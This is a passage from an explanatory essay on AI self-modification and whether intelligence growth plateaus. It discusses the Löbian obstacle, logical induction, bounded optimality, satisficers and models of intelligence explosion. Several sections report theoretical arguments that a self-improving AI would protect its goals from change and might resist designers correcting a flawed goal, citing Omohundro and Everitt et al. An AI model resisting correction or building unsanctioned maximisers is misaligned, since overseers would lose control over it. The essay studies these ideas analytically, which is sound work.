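*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* suggests letting the second agent think but not act. The first agent can then judge each conclusion individually, such as by checking a proof line by line, instead of having to accept in advance that everything the second agent concludes will be correct. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

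The computer scientist Nada Amin made a related proposal in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (2026), which argues that recent progress in language models and software verification is a reason to reconsider programs that modify themselves. Each modification would have to carry a proof, so that people could establish properties of the whole system even as it changed. For instance, if a fixed checker accepts new code only with a proof that the code never deletes a user's files, the system could change any number of times without losing this property. Trust does not weaken with each change, because the designers trust the checker and the program never has to prove that the checker is sound.

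It is much easier to prove that code never deletes files than to prove that it will earn more reward over the machine's whole life. But the easier proof guarantees only that the new code won't delete files, and it may be worse in every other way. Because the checker is fixed, the system can never adopt a change whose safety the checker's theory cannot prove.

Whether this limit matters depends on how far a system is meant to improve itself. Abram Demski, who works on tiling agents, published *seeking collaborators* in November 2024. A reader replied that the Löbian obstacle seems important for systems that improve themselves all the way to superintelligence, but makes the research considerably harder. The reader preferred to assume that the learning algorithm has a fixed "meta level" general enough to let the rest of the system become very powerful.

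Another line of work changes the logic. In the standard logics of knowledge, which game theorists and computer scientists often use, whatever an agent knows is true, and the agent knows this. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that these logics become inconsistent once they include self-referential sentences, because Löb's argument then applies to every statement. Logics of belief assume less, but even requiring that an agent never believe a contradiction makes them inconsistent in the same way. The paper proposes two logics that avoid this while keeping a plausible account of human knowledge and belief. They can describe an agent that reasons about its own beliefs, but such an agent still needs a reason to trust a successor.

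### Trusting later beliefs without proof

Fallenstein and Soares doubt that real agents will base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs. They treat proof as the best available formal model of how an agent can reason abstractly about its successor. An agent that reasons with probabilities could trust its successor without being certain, which might avoid the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem.

In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI developed this idea as logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It treats each probability as the price of a share that pays 1 if the statement is true. Every day an algorithm sets prices while a separate program proves more theorems. Simulated traders buy and sell shares, using strategies that a computer can calculate reasonably quickly. The algorithm must prevent any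 trader from making unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. It does this by simulating more and more traders and looking for prices at which their combined orders would gain almost nothing, whatever the truth turned out to be. Each day's prices are approximately a fixed point of a rule that raises the price of any share the traders want to buy and lowers the price of any they want to sell.

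The price of every statement converges. If a price kept falling below 0.4 and rising above 0.6 forever, a trader could keep buying low and selling high, gaining at least 0.2 each time, with no limit on the total. The prices of theorems converge to 1 and those of refuted statements to 0. The price of a statement that the theory can neither prove nor refute settles between the two. As with Solomonoff's predictor, the beliefs converge while the method that produces them stays the same, and no program can calculate in general how long convergence will take.

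A logical inductor also comes to trust its later beliefs. Supposing that its future self will give a statement a probability above 90%, it now gives that statement a probability of at least about 90%, with an error that shrinks towards zero over time. Löb's theorem does not rule out this kind of trust, because the inductor never has to prove that everything it will believe is true.

An agent that can trust its later beliefs still needs a way to choose actions. An inductor corrects its prices when the theorem prover settles a statement, but nothing similar shows what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. An agent that wrongly expects a rewrite to be disastrous may never try it, much as AIXI can remain stuck with a bad policy. The guarantees also hold only in the long run, whereas a single self-modification might be irreversible. If the theory cannot refute the claim that someone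 will eventually press the button, the price of that claim never falls to zero, however long the button goes unpressed. The wiki entry *tiling agents* includes a 2018 post called *Logical Inductor Tiling and Why it's Hard* in its reading list.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* extends later work on agents that expect to choose well in the future. If an agent knew that its future self would always take the best available action, it would have no reason to change how it chooses. The paper instead assumes that the agent's prediction of its later choice has an error of at most ε. This error does not grow, so no self-modification looks more than ε better than staying the same. For example, if a decision is worth up to 10 points and ε is 0.1, the agent might still modify itself for an apparent gain of 0.1 points. For the agent to tile, its error would have to shrink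 towards zero as it learned, across all the modifications it might consider, including those that change what it observes next.

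## When an agent has reason to stop improving

An agent that could prove every rewrite safe might still have no reason to make one. Further thought might take more resources than it is worth, or the agent's goals might require no more intelligence. There might be no higher kind of mind for it to become, or extra intelligence might achieve little in the world. Any of these could give the agent reason to stop at some level of intelligence, but they rest on different assumptions, so one can be true when the others are not.

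### When thinking costs more than it returns

Herbert Simon illustrated satisficing in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) with someone selling a house. The seller does not know what later buyers will offer, so she cannot work out the best moment to sell. Instead, she sets an acceptable price and takes an offer that meets it. Simon called such a standard an aspiration level, and suggested that it rises when people easily find options that meet it and falls when they don't. The standard therefore depends on how hard the search is, whereas the limit that stopped Ashby's homeostat was fixed.

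Metareasoning, or reasoning about whether to keep reasoning, offers a basic rule: stop when the next computation is worth less than the time and resources it would use. I. J. Good, who had predicted the intelligence explosion, later used the name "type II rationality" for maximising expected utility with the time and effort of deliberation taken into account. A reader of David Althaus's *In Praise of Maximizing* (2015) similarly points out that we can include the effort of a search in the problem we are optimising. An agent that stops early for this reason is still a maximiser, but it maximises the gain minus the value of the time and resources it uses.

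Suppose successive steps of thought improve a plan by 8, 4, 2 and 1 points, and each step uses time and energy worth 1.5 points.

| Step | Gain | Total gain | Total cost | Gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 1.5 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 2 | 14 | 4.5 | 9.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 15 | 6 | 9 |

The agent stops after the third step, because the fourth would subtract 1.5 points for computation and add only 1. If computation becomes half as expensive, each step subtracts 0.75 points, so the agent also takes the fourth step but stops before a fifth that would add 0.5. At a thousandth of the original price, it takes 13 steps. But if the gains keep halving, they cannot total more than 16 points, so the ten extra steps raise the total gain only from 14 to just under 16.

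With a different law of returns, cheaper computation matters far more. If the gains from successive steps are 8 divided by 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, the agent takes 5 steps at the original cost and gains about 18 points. At a thousandth of the cost, it takes 5,333 steps and gains about 73. Under the stopping rule, the agent stops improving at any given price of computation, but its total gain has no limit as that price falls.

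An agent can also stop too early if it compares only the next step's gain with the resources that step uses. Suppose each step must gain at least 1.5 points to justify its resources. A first step that gains 1 point falls short, but if it makes possible a second step that gains 10, the two together gain 11 points and need only 3. A better rule looks at whole sequences of steps, but evaluating them takes computation too, so at some point the agent has to rely on a rough estimate.

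Under this rule, an agent can have good reason to stop revising an answer long before it has reason to stop improving its own design. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2013) points out in *Rational agents have universal drives* that an agent spends resources on an efficiency improvement once but benefits from it for the rest of its life. Suppose a rewrite takes away 1.5 points once and adds 0.01 points to every later task. The agent recovers the loss after 150 tasks. If it has a million tasks ahead, the rewrite is worthwhile for any gain above 1.5 millionths of a point per task.

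Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), evaluate whole programs instead of single steps of thought. For a machine M and a class of environments E, a program is bounded-optimal if it is

arg max V(l, M, E), over all programs l that M can run,

where V is the expected utility of running l on M in those environments. The definition includes the cost of thinking automatically, because a program that thinks for too long will act too late.

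For example, suppose a mail-sorting machine has one second to read each address. One program takes half a second and is right 90% of the time, while another takes one and a half seconds and is right 99% of the time. If these are the only programs available, the faster one is bounded-optimal. On a machine twice as fast, the more accurate program finishes in three quarters of a second and becomes the better choice. A bounded-optimal program is therefore a fixed point of design for given hardware, but new hardware can make a different program optimal.

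The definition of bounded optimality does not count the time spent finding the best program. This makes sense when an engineer does the work beforehand, but a system that redesigns itself has to use its own time. If a mail-sorting machine would leave a lot of mail unsorted while it searched for a better reader, it might do best to stop before reaching the bounded-optimal design.

*Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* describes how a whole engineering field can settle in this way. Early designs can be improved without sacrificing anything, but later ones approach a Pareto frontier, where making a design better in one respect makes it worse in another. The essay argues that programmers quickly exhausted what each generation of video game hardware could do, and that nobody will ever run a modern graphics engine on an old Atari. Each new generation of hardware partly reset the frontier. The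 essay also claims that the human brain is already close to such a frontier, which is much harder to establish than the limits of game hardware.

### Keeping a goal while gaining capability

The best-known argument about an agent's goals is that they give it reason to keep improving, though they might also give it reason to stop. Omohundro (2008) argues in *The Basic AI Drives* that goal-seeking systems of almost any design will tend to improve themselves and protect their goals. A robot that wants to win chess games has reason to make its search faster, because it will then win more of them for the rest of its existence. It also has reason to prevent anyone from adding checkers to its goals, since it would then spend less time on chess and win fewer games.

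Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, allows three exceptions. An agent might have a peculiar goal about the goal stored in its own memory, such as wanting that stored goal to have the value zero. It might save space by deleting part of a very long goal that it expects never to need. Or it might give itself a real desire for revenge and show this to its rivals, so that they believe its threats and leave it alone.

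Omohundro also expects self-improvement to make agents more consistent. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever, paying for fuel and never ending up better off. An agent that examines its own design has reason to remove such a flaw before anyone exploits it. Omohundro calls rational systems an "attracting surface" for systems that improve themselves. On this account, the way the agent makes decisions converges, but its capability can keep growing, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and a rational agent will try to acquire them.

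An agent that wants to preserve its goal can have reason to pause its self-improvement. Suppose a rewrite would make it 10% better at achieving its goal but has a 20% chance of replacing the goal with a useless one. The rewrite then multiplies its expected success by 1.1 × 0.8, or 0.88, so the agent should refuse. It has reason to wait until it can check its successor's goals more reliably. This is the problem of trusting a successor, which Löb's theorem makes difficult.

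Omohundro's argument assumes that an agent judges any change to its goal by its current goal. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) show what happens when it doesn't. They consider three kinds of agent, each of which can rewrite the utility function that scores its experiences from 0 to 1. A hedonistic agent scores the future with whatever utility function it will have then. An ignorant agent uses its current utility function but assumes that rewriting it won't change how it chooses actions later. A realistic agent also uses its current utility function, but correctly predicts how a rewrite would change its later actions.

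In their example, a chess program discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose it currently earns 0.6 points per move on average, and would earn only 0.05 by its original standard if it stopped caring about chess. Let each later move count 0.9 times as much as the one before, so that a steady score of 1 is worth 10 in total. From the next move on, the three agents value their options as follows:

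| Agent | Keep the goal | Replace the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.5 |

The hedonistic agent replaces its goal. The ignorant agent is indifferent to changing itself, so it may damage itself by accident. The realistic agent keeps its goal, and Everitt and colleagues prove that any change an optimal realistic agent makes to itself leaves its later choices just as good, judged by its original goal.

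This theorem assumes that the agent's initial policy is already optimal, so it does not show that the agent will become more capable. Only its running speed could still improve, and the model ignores that. A realistic agent may even have reason to make itself less able to learn. Everitt and colleagues warn that such an agent may rewrite itself to stop exploring, because exploration usually lowers expected utility in the short run. If its picture of the world is wrong, it will then keep that mistake along with its goal. It may also resist designers who want to correct a badly specified goal.

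The theorem fails for agents that are not perfectly rational, and real agents are not. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) studies agents that sometimes choose badly, have slightly wrong values, misunderstand their environment or discount the future incorrectly. It finds that self-modification can make their performance deteriorate exponentially, and can gradually misalign an agent that started out aligned. For instance, if every rewrite preserved 99% of an agent's performance, a hundred rewrites would leave it with about 37%.

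### Whether a satisficer stays a satisficer

Stuart Armstrong argues in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) that giving an agent a modest goal may not limit it. His satisficer's goal is an expected total of at least nine paperclips, which it meets once it is 90% sure of having made ten. But it could also meet the goal by turning itself into a maximiser, and that may be the easiest way for a system that can rewrite itself. A maximiser always takes the action with the highest expected number of paperclips, so it will do at least as well by that measure as a satisficer in the same position.

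A reader called BruceyB gave an example in which the satisficer has to change. Sally goes on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips, and if she wins, she can take 9 or turn them down and get 10. A satisficer with a target of 9 would take the 9, so before the toss its expected total is (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below the target. A maximiser would turn down the 9 and get 10, so its expected total is (8 + 10)/2 = 9. Sally therefore reaches her target only by becoming a maximiser before the toss, or by committing herself to the maximiser's strategy in advance.

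Other readers objected to Armstrong's definition of the target. His agent cares about the expected number of paperclips, so it would accept a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, which has an expected value of 10. An agent that gets no value from paperclips beyond the ninth would reject that gamble. In Sally's case, it would value 9 and 10 paperclips equally and have no reason to rewrite itself. Armstrong replied that such an agent is already a maximiser, with a bounded utility function. He and his critic agreed that, by either definition, satisficers are maximisers or tend to become them.

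Another objection is that an agent that expects to reach its target anyway has no motive to change. This is right, but Armstrong argues that it also has no motive to stay the same, since every option above the target is equally acceptable. Requiring the agent to avoid falling below the target later does not solve the problem, because it could comply by blinding itself to bad news. An agent forbidden to rewrite itself might still build a separate maximiser to do its work.

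Armstrong's satisficer loses nothing by going further. Suppose an agent values nine paperclips at 9 points, gives no points for any more, and is 99% sure that it has nine. Checking until it is 99.9% sure adds 0.081 points to its expected score, and reaching 99.99% adds another 0.0081. If checking takes away no points, the agent always has a reason to do more of it and to become better at it. If each round takes away 0.05 points, the agent stops after the first. A bounded goal can make a level of capability sufficient if going further also lowers the agent's score, but neither a bounded goal alone nor an agreement to accept nine paperclips does so reliably.

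An agent's goals can stay fixed while its capability keeps growing. An unlimited goal can give the agent a permanent reason to become more capable, and an agent with a limited goal may still seek more capability to make success more certain. To give the agent a reason to stop improving, the goal would have to restrict growth directly, for instance by requiring the agent to use few resources. The agent would then have reason to preserve that restriction along with the rest of its goal.

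### Whether there is a higher kind of mind

A level of intelligence could also be called sufficient if no mind above it could understand anything more. The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people have already reached that level. He calls them universal explainers, meaning that they can in principle create any explanation that any other mind could. A more advanced mind might think faster or remember more, but people could make up the difference with computers and other tools.

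Deutsch's argument builds on the universality of computation. A computer that can perform a few basic operations can run any program, given enough time and memory. Computers above that threshold can be faster, but they can't compute a new class of functions. Deutsch thinks the ability to explain has a similar threshold, which people have crossed and other animals have not. He also argues that a part of the world permanently beyond human understanding would be no different for us from a world governed by magic, and that we have no good reason to believe in such a world.

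The step from computation to explanation is the weak point. A person with enough paper could carry out every operation of a superior mind by hand and still might not understand its conclusions, just as a clerk who adds up figures for a physicist might not understand the physics. A laptop is a universal computer, but it can't explain anything without a suitable program. Deutsch accepts this last point but holds that people have such a program. The success of science supports him, since people evolved to hunt and gather and now understand the insides of stars. But that success can't show that people can reach every explanation, because we wouldn't know about the ones we had missed.

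In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that a higher kind of mind is possible. He distinguishes a mind like ours but much faster, a large group of minds that work well together, and a mind that is qualitatively smarter. He illustrates the third kind by comparing people with other animals, since a chimpanzee that thought a thousand times faster would still not be a mathematician. He also notes that some people lack a specific mental ability despite otherwise normal intelligence, which suggests there may be useful abilities that all of us lack.

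Deutsch can answer that chimpanzees are below the threshold, so the comparison shows nothing about minds above it. Bostrom's point about missing abilities is harder to dismiss, though a missing ability may only make some explanations slower to find. Suppose we must try 2⁴⁰ combinations of ideas to find an explanation, and a mind with better intuitions needs to try only 2²⁰. Both can find it, but if the better mind takes a day, ours takes almost 2,900 years testing combinations at the same speed.

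The two views are closer than they seem. Bostrom says that all three of his kinds of superintelligence have the same indirect reach, since each could eventually build the others. They may still differ in direct reach, which is what they can do without first building something better. If Deutsch is right, there is a limit to the kinds of mind that can exist, but he expects knowledge to grow forever. His argument also gives a system no reason to stop getting faster. A machine that did three thousand years of human research in a day would not be a higher kind of mind in his sense, but it would fully fit what Good described.

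### What more intelligence achieves in the world

Even if a mind can keep improving, the improvement may make little difference. Economists ask how much an extra worker or machine adds to production when everything else stays the same. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little from more pilots. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposes asking the same question about intelligence. He calls the answer the marginal returns to intelligence.

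Amodei lists several things that can hold a very intelligent system back. Experiments take time, because cells and animals grow at their own pace and many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, six for planning and analysis and four for experiments that have to run one after another. Even with infinitely fast thought, developing the drug would still take four years. The system may also lack data. Particle physicists already have many theories, and Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do much better without a bigger accelerator, though they might build one sooner.

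Some systems are unpredictable for any mind. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If an error in a weather forecast grows tenfold every day, measurements a thousand times more precise extend the forecast by only three days. Laws, habits and governments also slow change, and an agent that respects people cannot simply override them. Physics sets absolute limits, such as the speed of light and the minimum energy needed to erase a bit.

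A simple formula shows how such limits work. Let I be the amount of intelligence available and P the amount of physical resources, such as laboratories, and suppose that output is

Y = 2PI/(P + I).

With P fixed at 1, raising I from 1 to 10 raises output from 1 to 1.82. Raising I to 100 brings output to 1.98, and it stays below 2 however large I becomes. Doubling P doubles this ceiling. Because output converges even as intelligence grows without limit, an agent that must use resources to become more intelligent will at some point have no reason to continue.

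The formula assumes that intelligence and physical resources are complements, so each is of little use without the other. To the extent that intelligence can replace physical resources, the ceiling rises or disappears. For example, a clever biologist may find a way to learn from cells in a dish what used to take years of animal experiments. Amodei expects that intelligence "increasingly routes around the other factors" but never removes them entirely.

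Amodei's own examples suggest the returns are still high in biology. Scientists had known about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. The same few people also tend to make several of the major discoveries, which suggests skill matters more than luck or money. Amodei thinks having many more talented researchers could increase the rate of such discoveries at least tenfold. This is an informed guess, and the CRISPR delay may look avoidable only because we now know the discovery was possible.

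Tasks also differ in how much intelligence they can use. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* argues that a network as large as the brain would be mostly wasted on the board game Go, because a tiny program can predict exactly how a move changes the board. But finding the best move is much harder than predicting the result of a given move, and a larger network might still find better moves. Noughts and crosses is a clearer example, because a child can learn to play it perfectly. Competing agents, however, may have reason to keep improving long after the improvements have stopped being useful for anything else, because a chess player who is only slightly better than every rival can win the championship.

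Some readers felt that Amodei had left out self-improvement. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* saw no argument that progress would stop at the level of the best humans, when AI systems might become radically smarter, faster and more numerous. Another pointed to a footnote in which Amodei accepts that AI will probably be used to build better AI. He expects this to have a smaller effect than people imagine, because factors other than intelligence will limit what the better systems achieve. This addresses the speed of medical progress but doesn't answer the first commenter's question about how intelligent the systems will become. Amodei writes in the same footnote that AI will keep getting smarter quickly.

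Amodei has since put more weight on self-improvement. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he writes that AI already produces much of Anthropic's code, substantially speeds up the company's work on the next generation of systems, and might be only one or two years from building its successors autonomously. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he reports that AI has advanced drastically faster since about that summer, and calls for developers to slow down so that safety work can keep up. These are the impressions of someone who runs an AI company. He can see its research better than outsiders can, but he also has a stake in how people see it.

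In the same essay, however, he still estimates that AI will take five to ten years to cure most major diseases. The 2024 essay gave the same range, counted from the arrival of what it calls powerful AI. He now describes much faster progress in AI but doesn't expect medicine to speed up as much. This fits his original argument if AI research, which can run most of its experiments on computers, depends less on slow physical processes than medicine does.

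## How the speed of improvement depends on the level reached

In AI research, the product can join in the work. Better AI systems help researchers make the next improvement sooner, but the next improvement may also be harder to find. Many models of recursive self-improvement combine both effects in one equation:

dA/dt = kA^r.

Here A is the capability reached so far, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, and k sets the overall pace. The growth exponent r measures how strongly the speed depends on the level. When A doubles, the speed rises by 41% if r is 0.5, by 100% if r is 1 and by 130% if r is 1.2.

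### What the exponent does

Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 1. Solving the equation gives A = e^t if r is 1 and, for any other r,

A(t) = [1 + (1 − r)t]^(1/(1 − r)).

| r | A(t) | A at t = 4 | A at t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1 + t/2)² | 9 | 12.25 |
| 1 | e^t | 55 | 148 |
| 1.2 | 1/(1 − t/5)⁵ | 3,125 | infinite |

With r at 1.2, A passes every finite level before t = 5. This is called singular growth, and it happens for every r above 1. A grows without limit as t approaches A(0)^(1 − r)/(k(r − 1)). *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) uses this value as the latest possible date for the singularity if growth is at least this fast.

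The difference comes from how the doubling time changes as the level rises. If r is 1, every doubling takes 0.69 units of time. If r is 0.5, the first doubling takes 0.83 units and each later one takes 41% longer than the one before. If r is 1.2, the first takes 0.65 units and each later one takes 13% less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 5 units of time.

A still grows without limit when the exponent r is below 1. With r at 0.5, A reaches a million at about t = 2,000, compared with t = 14 for exponential growth. Even with r at −1, where every gain slows the next, A equals √(1 + 2t) and eventually passes any level. Diminishing returns of this kind therefore can't cause a plateau, which would have to come from something outside the equation.

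The speed of growth also depends on k, not just on the exponent r. Thorstad (2024) points out in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that intelligence growing exponentially at 2% a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. With r at 1.2 and k at 0.01 per year, the singularity would be 500 years away.

### Where the exponent comes from

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for how researchers produce ideas:

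dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1 − β).

A is now the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated work. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers raises their output by only 41%. The exponent β is positive, which means ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

With a fixed number of researchers, the exponent on A is 1 − β, so technology grows more slowly than an exponential. Jones attributed its actual exponential growth to a growing population. AI could change this because better technology would directly supply more researchers. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how recent models use this idea. Let A be the efficiency of AI systems that can already do research as well as people, and let C be the computing power they run on. Twice the efficiency then means twice as many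 AI researchers on the same chips, so L = CA. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1 + λ − β).

If C stays constant, this is the growth equation with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is singular if λ is greater than β, which means the extra researchers more than make up for the harder ideas. For instance, with λ at 0.6, r is 1.2 if β is 0.4 but 0.5 if β is 1.1.

In some papers, r stands for the ratio λ/β instead. The ratio and the growth exponent both exceed 1 when λ exceeds β, but their values can differ. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, the ratio is 1.5 and the growth exponent is 1.2, so using a published r in the growth equation requires checking which one it is.

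Ord adds that this model describes an explosion of efficiency, with ever more researchers of the same quality. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent, which the model does not cover.

### The dispute over returns

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asks how much a system's thinking ability grows when the system uses it to improve itself. He illustrates the possible answers with the first man-made self-sustaining nuclear reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron produced an average of 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled in intensity every two minutes until the team shut it down. If the number had been below 1, the reaction would have levelled off.

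The case for low returns is that most search problems need exponentially more computing for each further step. Suppose that investing w units of work returns only log(w) units. An AI that invests 1,000 units then gets back 6.908. If it reinvests these along with the original 1,000, it gets back 6.915, and further rounds hardly change the result.

Yudkowsky argues against this by citing human evolution. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so gains in intelligence did not need exponentially more selection. He calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified", and it covers only the climb to the human level. It is evidence against returns falling sharply before that level, but further gains may become much harder well above it.

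Chalmers uses a different example, Alan Turing, to support his proportionality thesis. He argues that a fairly small difference between Turing and an average person was enough for Turing to design a computer when the average person would design nothing of importance. He therefore expects a 10% gain in intelligence to bring breakthroughs that raise the next generation's intelligence by more than 10%. Thorstad objects that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer. Chalmers can avoid this objection by referring to design ability instead of intelligence, but it is then unclear whether Turing's machines had any such ability to pass on.

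Thorstad also objects that the example comes from the very start of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, so it cannot show that returns will stay high through many generations. This seems right. He argues that sustained explosive growth would be extraordinary, so its advocates need unusually strong evidence. He also argues that ideas in most fields get harder to find. For example, a billion dollars of research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. Keeping up Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years, took eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971.

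The chip figures are weaker evidence against an explosion than they look. Over those 43 years, the number of transistors doubled about 21 times, while research effort doubled a little more than four times. If better chips could have supplied the research effort, each doubling of transistors would have added far more effort than the next doubling needed. In Jones's terms, ideas get harder to find whenever β is positive, but this prevents singular growth only if β is at least as large as λ. The obstacle in the chip industry is that researchers also need factories, which better chips do not build.

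Thorstad calls such obstacles bottlenecks. If nine tenths of a process can become infinitely fast but the rest cannot speed up, the whole becomes at most ten times faster. Yudkowsky answers that an intelligent agent will look for a way around whatever holds it back, unlike a heap of uranium, which does not push out the rod that slows its reaction. The agent may not find one, but even a single tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into a year. Ord considers this dangerous even though the shape of the curve stays the same.

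François Chollet argued in a 2017 essay that science already builds on its own results, yet advances at a roughly steady pace despite exponentially growing effort. Yudkowsky's paper answers arguments of this kind by pointing out that people have never been able to use their discoveries to give themselves bigger brains, faster neurons or better mental algorithms, so the history of science only shows how progress goes without such improvements. This is a reason AI might be different, but it does not show that returns will be high once those improvements are possible.

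*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* describes a company that reinvests its profits in research until it rules the world, and asks why this never happens. If a company makes $10 million worth of goods a year and spends $5 million on research that cuts costs by 3%, it saves $300,000 a year and needs more than 16 years to recover the money. A company making $200 million worth of goods would recover it in ten months, so the result depends on how widely an improvement applies. An improvement to an AI model applies to every copy of it, which favours reinvestment. Both sides of the debate need measurements of how quickly AI research gets harder compared with how much AI adds to it.

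### Faster than exponential without a singularity

A measured exponent above 1 would not settle the matter either. Ord replaces kA^r with an unspecified function of capability:

dA/dt = f(A).

When capability rises at speed f(A), a small gain dA takes time dA/f(A). The time needed to pass every finite level is therefore

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from the starting level to infinity.

Suppose intelligence at level A improves at a rate f(A) that is always positive. The total time needed to pass through every higher level is the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting level to infinity. Growth is singular, meaning that A becomes infinite in a finite time, exactly when this total is finite. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. If f(A) is A² and A starts at 1, the total is 1 unit of time. If f(A) is A, the total is infinite, because each doubling takes equally long.

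Growth can also be faster than any exponential and still never become singular. Ord's main example is

dA/dt = A log A.

If A starts at e (about 2.7), the solution is A = e^(e^t). A reaches about 15 at t = 1, 1,600 at t = 2 and 10⁶⁴ at t = 5. Its number of digits doubles every 0.69 units of time, but A is always finite.

Such growth could come from researchers who learn from one another. If there are A AI researchers and each contributes in proportion to log A, their combined output is proportional to A log A. According to Ord, the inventor Ray Kurzweil preferred this form because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. The range is narrow, though, since raising log A to the power 1.01 brings back the singularity.

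This example also shows why a measured exponent cannot settle whether growth will become singular. Under A log A, the estimate of r at each level is 1 + 1/log A, which is 2 at the start and 1.07 when A reaches a million. It always stays above 1, but the growth never becomes singular. Conversely, a process can have an exponent below 1 for a long time and become singular later. The blow-up condition depends on f at every level up to infinity, but we can measure f only at levels already reached. Ord therefore treats an exponent above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 as limited evidence against it.

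Even a steadily rising growth rate need not lead to a singularity. If capability grows at a continuous monthly rate that starts at zero and rises by 10 percentage points each month, it is multiplied by e^(0.05t²) after t months. After two years it has grown more than a trillionfold, but it is still finite.

### Generation time

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, as if every gain immediately helped produce the next. In practice, developers have to design, train and test a new system before it can contribute. The time this cycle takes is called the generation time.

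Fermi's reaction was controllable because its neutron generations were slow enough. At 1.0006 new neutrons for each old one, doubling takes about 1,155 generations. A small share of the neutrons came out late, so those generations took two minutes. Yudkowsky notes that if the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had reached 1.0006 on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

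If generation times cannot shrink towards zero, growth cannot reach infinity in a finite time. One example is a rule that adds A² to the level A in each round, starting from A = 1. The continuous-time version, dA/dt = A², reaches infinity at t = 1. In separate rounds, the level rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442, which is extremely fast, but it remains finite after any finite number of rounds.

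Ord proves a general theorem about this. Let Tₙ be the length of round n and let ΔAₙ be the capability it adds. Growth is singular if and only if

T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, and ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … is infinite.

If the rounds of improvement take an infinite total time, only finitely many fit in before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite on that date. If the gains have a finite total, capability can never rise by more than that total. If the total time is finite and the total gain is infinite, all the rounds finish before a certain date and together carry capability past every level.

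Growth can be singular even if the gains shrink. Suppose successive rounds of improvement add 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and take 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on of a year. The total gain has no limit, but the total time is one year, so growth is singular. If the rounds instead take 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on of a year, the total time has no limit, and growth is not singular however large the gains are. A singularity therefore depends much more on how fast the rounds shorten than on how much each one adds.

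The singular case requires the rounds to become very short. After fifty rounds, capability has risen by only about 3.5, but a round must take less than thirty billionths of a second.

Ord takes a more realistic example from a 1985 paper by Ray Solomonoff. Suppose computer speed doubles after every two years of research, and AI systems take over the research. Once their speed has doubled, they need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on:

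2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years.

If the first doubling takes two years and each doubling makes later work go twice as fast, the singularity arrives after four years. If each doubling also takes 14% more work than the last, roughly the historical rate for chips, the total rises to about 4.7 years. If each takes twice as much work as the last, every doubling takes two years and growth is exponential.

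Now suppose no round can take less than a week, perhaps because engineers need that long to make and install new hardware. The first seven doublings take just under four years and make the computers 128 times as fast. From then on, speed doubles once a week. A floor of three months takes effect sooner:

| Shortest possible round | Speed after 4 years | Speed after 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | Infinite | – |
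| One week | 256 times | About 10¹⁸ times |
| Three months | 32 times | 512 times |

Both floors rule out a singularity, but growth would still be hard to manage with a one-week floor. In this example, the length of the shortest possible round matters more than whether growth is singular.

Ord thinks there is very likely a floor on generation time, the time one round of self-improvement takes. An AI system can rewrite the software around its model in seconds, but such quick rounds improve only a small part of the system and soon stop producing gains. Training a better model takes months, and developing a new way to make chips can take decades. Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times.

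### How growth ends

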